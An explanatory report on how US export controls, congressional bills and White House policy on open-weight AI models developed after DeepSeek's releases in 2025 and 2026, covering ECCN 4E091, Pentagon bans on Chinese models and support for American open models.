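# How US policy on open-weight AI models changed after DeepSeek

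## What did the January 2025 export rule control, and what happened to it?

An AI model consists of computer code and a very large set of numbers, called weights, learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private and sell access over the internet, so those models are closed-weight. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, whether or not the developer also shares the training data and code. Meta released the best-known American open-weight models in 2023 and 2024, and DeepSeek and Alibaba release theirs from China.

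Releasing a model's weights is permanent. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can fix it, refuse a customer or switch it off, but it can do none of this once a few thousand people have copied the weights. Users can also train away the refusals that a developer built in, such as refusals to help with a weapon. The benefit of open weights is that people can inspect and adapt them for many uses, from safety research to translation software.

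Before DeepSeek, the federal government's position on open-weight models came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. In its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights and prepare to act on those risks, but not to restrict the weights based on the evidence available at the time.

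DeepSeek released its V3 model, with open weights, on 26 December 2024. On 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first US export control on model weights, which exempted open weights. A week later, on the day Donald Trump took office, DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. On 27 January, as American investors reacted, the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value, nearly $600 billion. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry that day, and members of Congress soon introduced bills against DeepSeek. BIS had issued its rule before R1 came out, so neither the control nor the exemption was a response to that model.

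### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), mainly controlled advanced AI chips. It required a licence to send them anywhere in the world and set quotas for most countries. It also created an export classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of any closed-weight model that took 10^26 or more operations to train.

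BIS chose to measure training operations because more computation generally yields a more capable model, though it conceded that better measures might appear. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weights below that level were already on computers around the world and foreign developers had comparable models, so a lower threshold would have achieved little. For a simple model, the number of operations is six times the number of weights times the number of training examples. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

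The count also included later fine-tuning and, in some cases, distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. When more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data and, if the other model was closed, the operations used to train it. For example, a small model trained with 10^24 operations, mainly on the unpublished outputs of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26, would count as more than 2 × 10^26.

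Above the threshold, an exporter needed a licence for every destination. BIS would presume denial unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 favoured places: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven other European countries. BIS justified this strict presumption by arguing that after a single leak, anyone who obtained the weights would permanently have the model's full abilities and could copy the weights at will.

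Most recipients from the favoured places did not need a licence, because an exception covered them. A British company could receive the weights in London, and could also keep them in its own data centre in Brazil if the site met security standards. A Brazilian company would have had to apply for a licence and could have expected a refusal. Neither company could take the weights to China or another country under a US arms embargo without a licence. The rule did not affect ordinary customers, because BIS put no new restriction on using a model through an application programming interface (API), the usual way for software to send questions to a model on its owner's computers.

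The control could also apply to models trained abroad on advanced chips that fell under US export rules. A company that used such chips in Abu Dhabi to train a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed a US licence to send the model's weights to Egypt.

### Three exclusions

4E091 did not cover published weights. An American laboratory with a model trained using 5 × 10^26 operations needed an export licence, which BIS would presumptively refuse, to send the weights to a single customer in Brazil. But it could, without a licence, post the same weights on a public website where that customer and everyone in China could download them. In its conditions for data-centre operators, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS added that nothing in them should prevent the intentional publication of weights, data or code. Export law has its own definition of "published",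 so the law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* told clients that many open-weight models would qualify, depending on the terms under which they were licensed to users.

BIS also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them. The benchmark was the number of training operations that the most efficient published methods would need to match the most advanced published model on widely used tests. WilmerHale described the test as a comparison of training operations, which could easily be misread as a comparison with the largest open model. If a company published a model that took 6 × 10^26 operations, and a more efficient developer could match it with 3 × 10^26, a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 would be exempt despite being over the ordinary threshold, but one that took 4 × 10^26 would need a licence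 even though it took fewer operations than the open model.

DeepSeek's efficiency exposes a weakness in this test. If an open model reaches the frontier with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, the benchmark can stay far below 10^26, and the exclusion then exempts no model that would otherwise need a licence. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would still need one, even if it were no better than the model anyone could download from DeepSeek. BIS used computation to measure capability, so the exclusion worked only as long as strong open models also took a lot of computation to train.

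The remaining exclusion covered derivative models, here closed models that a company makes by training published weights further. The permitted amount of extra training differs between accounts:

| Text | Extra training allowed, whichever figure is higher |
|---|---|
| The 4E091 entry in the rule | 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the benchmark number |
| BIS's preamble to the rule | 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the benchmark number |
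| WilmerHale's summary | 10^25 operations, or 10% of the training operations |

The entry is the operative text. WilmerHale's lower figures may come from the version that BIS posted before publication in the Federal Register. BIS told exporters in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the Federal Register version prevails where the two differ.

The difference could determine whether a company needs a licence. Suppose the best open model was trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and is also the benchmark. A company trains it for another 2.2 × 10^25 operations and keeps the result closed. The total, 1.02 × 10^26, is over the threshold, but the company needs no licence because the extra training is under 2.5 × 10^25. It would need one under the preamble's figure or WilmerHale's. If the extra training were 3 × 10^25, it would need one under any version.

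BIS gave three reasons for not controlling open weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because they were trained with less computation and partly because closed developers had better methods that they kept secret. It also thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks, because small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattack, small companies could build products that the large developers would not, and governments could examine the models. BIS said this judgement held "for now" and, citing NTIA, promised to keep monitoring.

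WilmerHale reported that BIS believed no existing model of any kind met the test. The preamble says this only of open-weight models, though BIS did describe models trained with 10^26 operations as the "next generation". Either way, the control was precautionary. It did not cover R1, which was below the size threshold and had published weights. But R1 still cast doubt on the factual part of BIS's case, because an open model had come close to the best closed ones sooner, and with far less computation, than BIS had assumed.

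### The rescission

Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department promised a formal notice in the Federal Register and a later replacement, and told officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, gave that instruction. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists the 4E091 control as part of the rule he set aside.

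BIS objected that the rule burdened American companies and harmed diplomacy. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, quotes its objection to "downgrading" dozens of countries "to second-tier status". Neither objection was specifically about weights. The country tiers did decide who could receive weights, but the dispute over them was mainly about chips, and Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the guidance that BIS issued with the announcement said that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US controls, and the department planned further warnings about the use of American chips to train Chinese models. The administration dropped the worldwide system in favour of one aimed at China, and dropped the control on closed weights with it, without offering an argument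 against that control.

An order not to enforce a rule does not repeal it, and in July 2026 the Federal Register's online record of the 2025 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) still had no note of repeal. The rule's rulemaking number did have a new title, "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", which comes from an entry in the government's agenda of planned rules.

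In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, whether the May press release was itself a "rule". The answer matters because agencies must send rules to Congress before they take effect. According to the GAO's decision on the matter, the export rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and added a licence requirement for the most advanced weights. The law firm Pillsbury described the rescission as only "planned" and said companies had to judge the risk of non-compliance for themselves.

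BIS came close to publishing the replacement once. On 26 February 2026 it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", after the White House plan of July 2025, to the White House's regulatory review office. It withdrew the rule on 13 March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. The agenda entry quoted in that article refers to rescinding "portions" of the diffusion rule, so the planned repeal might have left some of it in place.

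4E091 probably stayed in the regulations, unenforced, at least until the summer of 2026. AGORA, which tracks AI laws, lists the rule as "defunct", which is fair in practice. But the legal difference between an unenforced rule and a repealed one matters more now than it did when BIS wrote the entry, which then covered few models or none. The leading closed models of 2026 have very probably passed 10^26 operations, and a later under secretary could withdraw Kessler's instruction not to enforce the rule.

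### The controls that followed

The administration later restricted the export of two closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Anthropic released their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November.

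The directive went well beyond the diffusion rule in one respect, because the department now required a licence merely to use the model, even for a customer in London or a British citizen in California. In 2025, BIS had exempted 18 favoured destinations and had not required a licence for API access.

It is disputed whether that use is an export at all. US law has long treated disclosing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, which supports the department's position, and a dangerous ability is just as dangerous when it is provided through an API. But the customer receives only answers, never the weights, and BIS itself presented API access in 2025 as the way the rest of the world would keep using the most advanced models. That does not settle the matter, since an agency can decline to use a power it has, but it makes it hard to argue that hosted access had always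 counted as an export of the model.

BIS returned to chips in November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes an interim final rule, announced on 16 November, to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls. The rule adds restrictions on exports to data centres in more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. It also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to obtain the licences. Data centres and chip exporters must look into who owns or controls their customers. BIS wrote that the rule was meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced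 models on American chips.

Remote use of chips had been a known gap, since a Chinese developer that cannot buy an advanced chip may still rent time on one in another country. The diffusion rule had addressed this through the weights, warning American cloud companies that training a 4E091 model for a foreign-owned customer would probably end in an illegal export. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* argued that the rescission reopened the gap. The November rule instead addresses it through the hardware and the customer. All five newly listed countries had been under quotas in the diffusion rule's middle group, so the administration restored for them some of the scrutiny it had lifted from well over a hundred countries. Johnson's account of the rule covers only chips and does not mention the weights entry.

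Khawam argues that export controls can still work against the risks of open weights, but only at the right "chokepoints", because developers lose control once they publish. The events of 2026 clearly support the last point. A single letter ended all users' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because only Anthropic was running them. That would not have worked for R1, whose weights were on other people's machines within hours of release.

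It is less certain that the remaining chokepoints, chips and closed weights, will hold. Chip controls limit how much computing power a developer can get, and V3 needed little. DeepSeek reported training it on about two thousand Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier US limits. Tighter controls have some value because they can slow the next Chinese model and make it more expensive to run for millions of users, but DeepSeek has shown that they may not prevent a good one. Controls on closed weights are also incomplete. A rival that cannot obtain a model's weights can still distil it by training another model on its answers, and the diffusion rule let companies keep selling access to those answers.

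BIS could also have controlled publication by requiring a licence before a developer posted weights above some threshold, and the phrase "for now" kept that possibility open. Such a rule would probably have faced a free-speech challenge, and it would have fallen almost entirely on American developers. On paper, BIS could have claimed the same authority over weights that a Chinese company trained on American chips, but it had no practical way to stop DeepSeek from uploading weights in Hangzhou.

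## Has Congress banned DeepSeek?

Congress has banned DeepSeek only in defence and intelligence work. A provision of the December 2025 defence law bars the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's AI, and a companion provision covers the intelligence agencies. Members of both parties have proposed wider bans that would cover civilian agencies or anyone who imports Chinese AI, but none had become law by October 2026. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek's models.

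### The app and the weights

Much of the early alarm was about DeepSeek's app, which sends users' questions to the company. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the law requires companies to help the intelligence services. But a company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines sends DeepSeek nothing. If it rents the model from an American host, the host sees the data and DeepSeek does not. Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate* quotes the China technology scholar Samm Sacks, who argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model.

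Running the weights locally addresses the worry about data, but not other concerns. A model trained to avoid or slant answers about Taiwan will still do so on a server in Ohio, though whoever runs it can try to change this with further training. Weights cannot open an internet connection by themselves, but a model can do harm if a company lets it write code or send email, and any flaw that its developer trained into it remains in the downloaded copy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, warned that ordinary tests may miss such behaviour.

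Misuse by third parties is a separate problem. The same report describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, and an American ban on using the model would not have stopped them.

### The Select Committee's report on DeepSeek

The Select Committee had investigated DeepSeek in April 2025. It found that the app sent Americans' data to China through systems linked to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. It also found that DeepSeek altered or suppressed answers to suit the Communist Party. The finding about data applies only to the app, but the one about censorship also applies to the weights, which CAISI, the government's model-testing office, later examined.

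The committee's other two findings were about how DeepSeek made its models. According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool*, the committee thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to copy leading American models. It also said that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that the United States now bars from export to China. Owning these chips does not show that anyone broke the law, because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to Chinese customers until October 2023.

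The distillation finding relied heavily on what OpenAI told the committee. OpenAI was a competitor of DeepSeek, and outsiders could not check its account records. In a paper on R1 published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained text written by other AI systems. Their denial therefore does not rule out that some OpenAI output went into the model.

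It is also uncertain how much distillation is "unlawful". OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' answers to build competing models, so a customer who does so breaches a contract. It is much less clear whether the customer also infringes a copyright or steals a trade secret. The case that distillation is unlawful would be stronger if the customer used false identities to open accounts. The 2026 House report cites federal findings that major Chinese developers did this through networks of proxies and fraudulent accounts.

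### Would Hawley's bill have made downloading a crime?

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the first and broadest of the bills on 29 January 2025, nine days after R1 came out. His office called DeepSeek a "data-harvesting" model in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025). That description fits the app, but the bill covered nearly all AI trade and research with China.

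News outlets reported that the bill would make downloading DeepSeek a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), does not mention downloading but largely supports that reading. Starting 180 days after enactment, it would ban importing AI "technology or intellectual property" developed in China. The bill's definitions of these terms include software, copyrighted works and trade secrets, so model weights would very probably count. Anyone who wilfully broke the ban would face export law's criminal penalties of a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

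The bill does not define "importation", so there is some doubt about whether it covers downloads. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the International Trade Commission's power over imported "articles" did not extend to digital files. Hawley's wording is broader, so a court might well decide that it does cover them. It is harder to say whether someone who downloads a copy from an American server imports anything. The bill's criminal penalties apply only to people who act "wilfully", which usually means that they knew the act was illegal. That would probably keep an uninformed hobbyist out of prison, but the civil penalties do not require wilfulness.

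The bill would also stop Americans from doing AI research with Chinese companies, universities or laboratories, or directly sending them research information or receiving it from them. A company that broke this rule could be liable for up to $100 million and an individual for up to $1 million, and either would lose federal contracts and grants. The bill would add the offence to the "aggravated felonies" for which the government can deport a permanent resident. It has no exemption for academic work, so a professor in Boston who wrote a paper with a colleague at a Beijing university could be liable even if they planned to publish everything. It would also prohibit investment in Chinese AI companies with ties to the military, surveillance or human rights abuses. Congress has not passed the bill.

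### The bills on government use

Later bills did not restrict private users. On 7 February 2025 Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), H.R. 1121, with 17 co-sponsors from both parties. It followed the 2022 law that banned TikTok from federal devices. The bill would require the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to tell agencies to remove DeepSeek's app, and the public would face no penalty. It targeted the app, which sends data to China, and did little about the model's weights. The House referred the bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and it has not become law.

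The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would go further by covering models. The government would keep a list of AI from foreign adversaries, and executive agencies could not buy or use anything on it. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* notes exceptions for research and counterterrorism. PYMNTS reported that a developer could get its product off the list with credible evidence that no foreign adversary controlled or influenced it. The House sponsors, according to MeriTalk, are John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the Select Committee. This bill has not become law either, but Congress soon adopted part of the idea for defence.

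### What became law

Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026 names DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that owns it. ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* reports that the Secretary of Defense had to exclude and remove the AI covered by the section from Pentagon systems within 30 days of enactment, and that contractors may not use that AI on Pentagon contracts. The secretary can waive the ban case by case, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists the grounds as research, training, evaluation and national security work such as counterterrorism. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that section 6604 gives the Director of National Intelligence a similar instruction.

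The contractor ban is narrower than the one Congress wrote for Huawei's equipment in section 889 of the 2019 defence law. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* compares the two, but describes the AI ban as covering use "during performance" of a contract. Section 889 stops the government from contracting with a company that uses the equipment anywhere in its business, even outside government work. A defence contractor may therefore let its marketing department use DeepSeek, as long as nobody uses it on Pentagon work. The summaries of section 1532 mention no special fine, but a contractor that breaks the rule could lose the contract, and one that lies about compliance could face a fraud suit.

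Accounts differ on how many other developers section 1532 covers. WilmerHale and the Congressional Research Service describe a ban on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* describes it as covering DeepSeek, High-Flyer and its associates, and companies that are on certain lists or under foreign influence. *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (Frontado, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, to its list of Chinese military companies. If AGORA's description is right and the section uses that list, the Pentagon extended the ban to Qwen without a new law.

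### Derivative models and the bills of 2026

Section 1532 leaves a gap for open weights because it covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek. An American company that retrains and renames R1 can argue that it developed the resulting model itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to close the gap in section 1651 of its fiscal 2027 NDAA, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), which it reported to the Senate on 15 June.

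Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes section 1651 as barring the Pentagon from buying or using models from ten named developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Tencent. The ban also covers derivative models, defined as those whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model. The four methods that count are fine-tuning, distillation, quantization (storing the weights with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines) and merging (combining the weights of several models).

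Because the ban covers distillation, it could be very wide. In January 2025 DeepSeek published versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained on R1's answers. If an American did the same with a fresh copy of Llama, the Pentagon might have to reject the resulting model even though it was built on American weights. Much would depend on how "substantially" is interpreted, because according to Zhou, section 1651 has no numerical test, unlike the diffusion rule.

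As of 15 October 2026, section 1651 was still a proposal. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, compared the NDAA that the full House had passed with a Senate version that had only cleared committee. The two chambers must agree on one version before the section can become law.

Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, on 1 October, which would apply to the whole federal government. According to Zhou, agencies could not use models from "foreign entities of concern" or buy software that relies on them, and they would have to remove what they already had. OMB would have 60 days to write the rules, and the bill makes exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. As with the earlier agency bills, the only penalty for an American software company would be losing government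 customers.

Suppose an American firm fine-tunes R1 on its own servers and sells the product to companies and to a federal agency. None of its customers' data goes to China. The measures would treat its sales as follows:

| Measure | Sales to companies | Sale to a federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's bill | Nothing bars the sale itself, but importing the weights after the ban began would be illegal | Same |
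| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Allowed | Probably allowed, since the product is not DeepSeek's app |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Allowed | Barred if a fine-tuned copy counts as the listed model |
| Section 1532 (in force) | Allowed, but a customer could not safely use the product on Pentagon contracts | Doubtful at the Pentagon; allowed at a civilian agency |
| Section 1651 | Allowed, with greater risk for defence contractors | Barred at the Pentagon; allowed at a civilian agency |
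| China FIREWALL Act | Allowed | Barred at every agency unless an exception applies |

Under current law, the firm could therefore sell to the Department of Agriculture but would take a serious risk by selling to the Army. A cautious firm might drop R1 altogether, because maintaining a second product for one customer is expensive. Zhou expects the narrow bans to have this kind of chilling effect on companies that serve the government or regulated industries.

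### Distillation and the Entity List

By October 2026, the executive branch had not put any Chinese model developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export controlled goods without a licence. Some developers and their affiliates are on it for other reasons. The department added Zhipu in January 2025, saying it had helped China's military. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the department added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to the data-centre operator Megaspeed over the suspected diversion of AI chips to China.

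Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would not stop the firm in the example, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. Zhipu is on the list and still publishes open weights that Americans can use. A listing could still hurt a developer by making chips and other American technology harder to get.

In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models through repeated queries. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that the draft would prompt officials to consider adding those organisations to the Entity List and imposing emergency economic sanctions. It would not require them to do either. In July administration officials condemned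 "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the government would treat smaller-scale copying differently.

American developers have meanwhile acted on their own. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic restricted how customers could edit past conversations with Claude and banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic says its measures reduced the amount of reasoning text a distiller could extract by 90 to 99%. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), people familiar with Zhipu's plans told Reuters in late November that its next flagship model was late, partly because of such safeguards. If they are right, distillation had contributed a good deal to Zhipu's progress, and technical defences can slow that progress without sanctions.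 The delay is weaker evidence about DeepSeek's work in 2024.

### The arguments over wider restrictions

The House committees cite Huawei to argue for acting now. Small American carriers bought its equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that models will be harder to remove, because companies adapt and rename them and build them into other products. But a supplier of network equipment can keep changing it through updates, whereas DeepSeek cannot alter or switch off a copy of R1 on someone else's server. The comparison works better as a warning about relying on future versions, and the committees note that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

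In House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committee chairmen also acknowledged that companies may choose Chinese models for their abilities, lower cost and ease of customisation. When officials considered a broader ban in the summer of 2026, 179 AI companies signed a letter against restricting Chinese open weights, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them, according to Just Security's *Regulate Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in cheap models, but OpenAI competes with those models. Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

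A broad ban would greatly hinder researchers, who need a copy of R1 to study its censorship or look for hidden flaws. Hawley's bill made no allowance for this work. Later measures generally allowed research or security testing, so this objection applies much less to them.

Enforcement is a harder problem. Khawam's point about lost control applies to users too, because an inspector cannot easily find every copy of the weights, let alone every product built on one. A purchasing rule is easier to enforce because the contract can require the seller to disclose what is in the product. The House committees want an "AI bill of materials" for this purpose, one of 12 recommendations described in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They would also bar Chinese models from all federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The administration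 has considered making companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Disclosure would discourage use without banning it, though a company might not know which models its suppliers had used.

A ban on private use would also raise a free-speech question. American courts have treated source code as speech, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people request foreign communist mail before the post office would deliver it. Courts have not settled whether model weights have the same protection. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's sale, citing the data the app collected on Americans. That reasoning could support a ban on DeepSeek's app, but would give little support to a ban on weights that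 send no data to China. Government purchasing rules largely avoid the free-speech question because the government has wide freedom to choose its own software.

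## What has the government done for American open-weight models?

The federal government has encouraged American companies to release open-weight models and has exempted those models from its new pre-release tests, but it has spent little on them. Private companies paid for the leading American open models of 2025 and 2026, mostly for commercial reasons.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House announced its support for open-weight models on 23 July 2025 in its *2025 AI Action Plan*. The plan's section on these models begins with their practical benefits. Startups can build on an open model without depending on one supplier, and organisations with sensitive data can run it on their own machines. Academics need the weights, and often the training data, to do rigorous experiments.

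The White House also argued that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in research and some areas of business. A software company in Nairobi that builds on Alibaba's Qwen, for example, will fit its tools and products to Qwen and will probably use the next version too. In an analysis of the plan, the newsletter Interconnects noted that startups building on open models mostly used Qwen, while larger companies were more hesitant about Chinese models. The White House wanted "leading open models founded on American values". The plan's section on open models does not name China or DeepSeek, but elsewhere the plan tells CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

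The section recommends five actions:

| Recommended action | Responsible body |
|---|---|
| Develop a financial market for computing power, for the benefit of startups and academics | NIST, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), with industry |
| Get technology companies to share more computing power, models, data and software with researchers | The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF leads |
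| Lay the foundations for a lasting organisation to run NAIRR | None named |
| Publish a new national plan for AI research and development | OSTP |
| Bring interested groups together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses | NTIA |

The first action addresses how cloud companies sell computing power. A customer who needs a lot of it must often sign a long contract, which most universities and many startups cannot afford. A university could buy a week's use of a thousand chips at the current price in a spot market, or fix the price now for a week next spring in a forward market. Either market would make it easier to get computing power for a short project, but training a large model would still be expensive.

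Only NTIA's task mentions open models. The other four actions would help researchers and small companies in general, including startups that keep their weights private.

The plan provides no money for any of this. It does not require anyone to publish weights, because the White House considered that decision "fundamentally up to the developer". It also does not say when a model would be too dangerous to release. NTIA had advised the government in 2024 to monitor the risks of open weights, but the plan's open-weight section does not discuss those risks. A separate section calls for the government to evaluate national security risks in the most advanced models, but does not make open release depend on the results.

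Even so, the endorsement surprised observers. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called it unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote in VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority* that many people were surprised. Hugging Face runs the main website for downloading open models, so it stood to gain from the policy.

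### Federal money and company releases

The clearest case of federal spending on open models is the NSF's funding of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. In August 2025, three weeks after the plan, the NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build open models for scientific research, with $75 million coming from the NSF. Ai2 publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, which makes its models more useful to researchers than most open-weight models. The NSF normally reviews large awards for many months, so it had probably chosen the project before the White House published the plan.

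The award is small by the standards of companies that train leading models. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that the New York startup Reflection AI spends about $150 million a month renting computing power at one data centre. The NSF's contribution would pay for about two weeks of that rental.

The government has also become a customer. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Reflection agreed in May 2026 to supply models to the Department of Energy and the Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon. The company had not yet released a model. Such contracts can be very important to an open-weight developer, which gives away its main product and has to earn money in other ways. But most of Reflection's support came from private investors and suppliers. When it raised $2 billion in 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks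 publicly praised the company, as eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge* reported, but he did not offer federal money.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August 2025. It was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced in March that an open model was coming, so the Action Plan, published 13 days before the release, did not prompt it.

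Several more American companies released open models in the second half of 2026. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling in July. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) said the company might keep later models closed. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, and Reflection released the weights of its first model, Beam, the next day. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Amazon (2026) said its customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and customise them with their own data.

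Reflection aimed Beam at companies that use Chinese models because they are cheap. Marshall (2026) explains in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that the company is competing on the cost of a finished task, which depends on both the price of each token and the number of tokens used. For example, a task costs 60 cents on a model that uses 600,000 tokens at $1 per million, but 40 cents on one that uses 200,000 tokens at $2 per million. Reflection told Forlini that Beam was three to four times as efficient as rival open models from Western companies, but that comparison excludes the Chinese models Beam has to displace.

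The plan may have reassured these companies that the government would not restrict their releases. It probably did little more than that, since the companies had commercial reasons to publish and used their own money.

### The testing exemption of August 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the risks of advanced AI, which included voluntary government testing of some models before release. On 4 August White House officials discussed the rules for these tests with the leading AI companies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the rules cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, so American open-weight models are exempt.

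The White House has not published the framework. Ramkumar's account in The Wall Street Journal relies on people familiar with the matter, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people. The two accounts agree on the exemption, but neither defines "state-of-the-art". Ramkumar's sources expected Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to be covered and thought Meta and SpaceX might not be. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that open models could still face review if their abilities jump.

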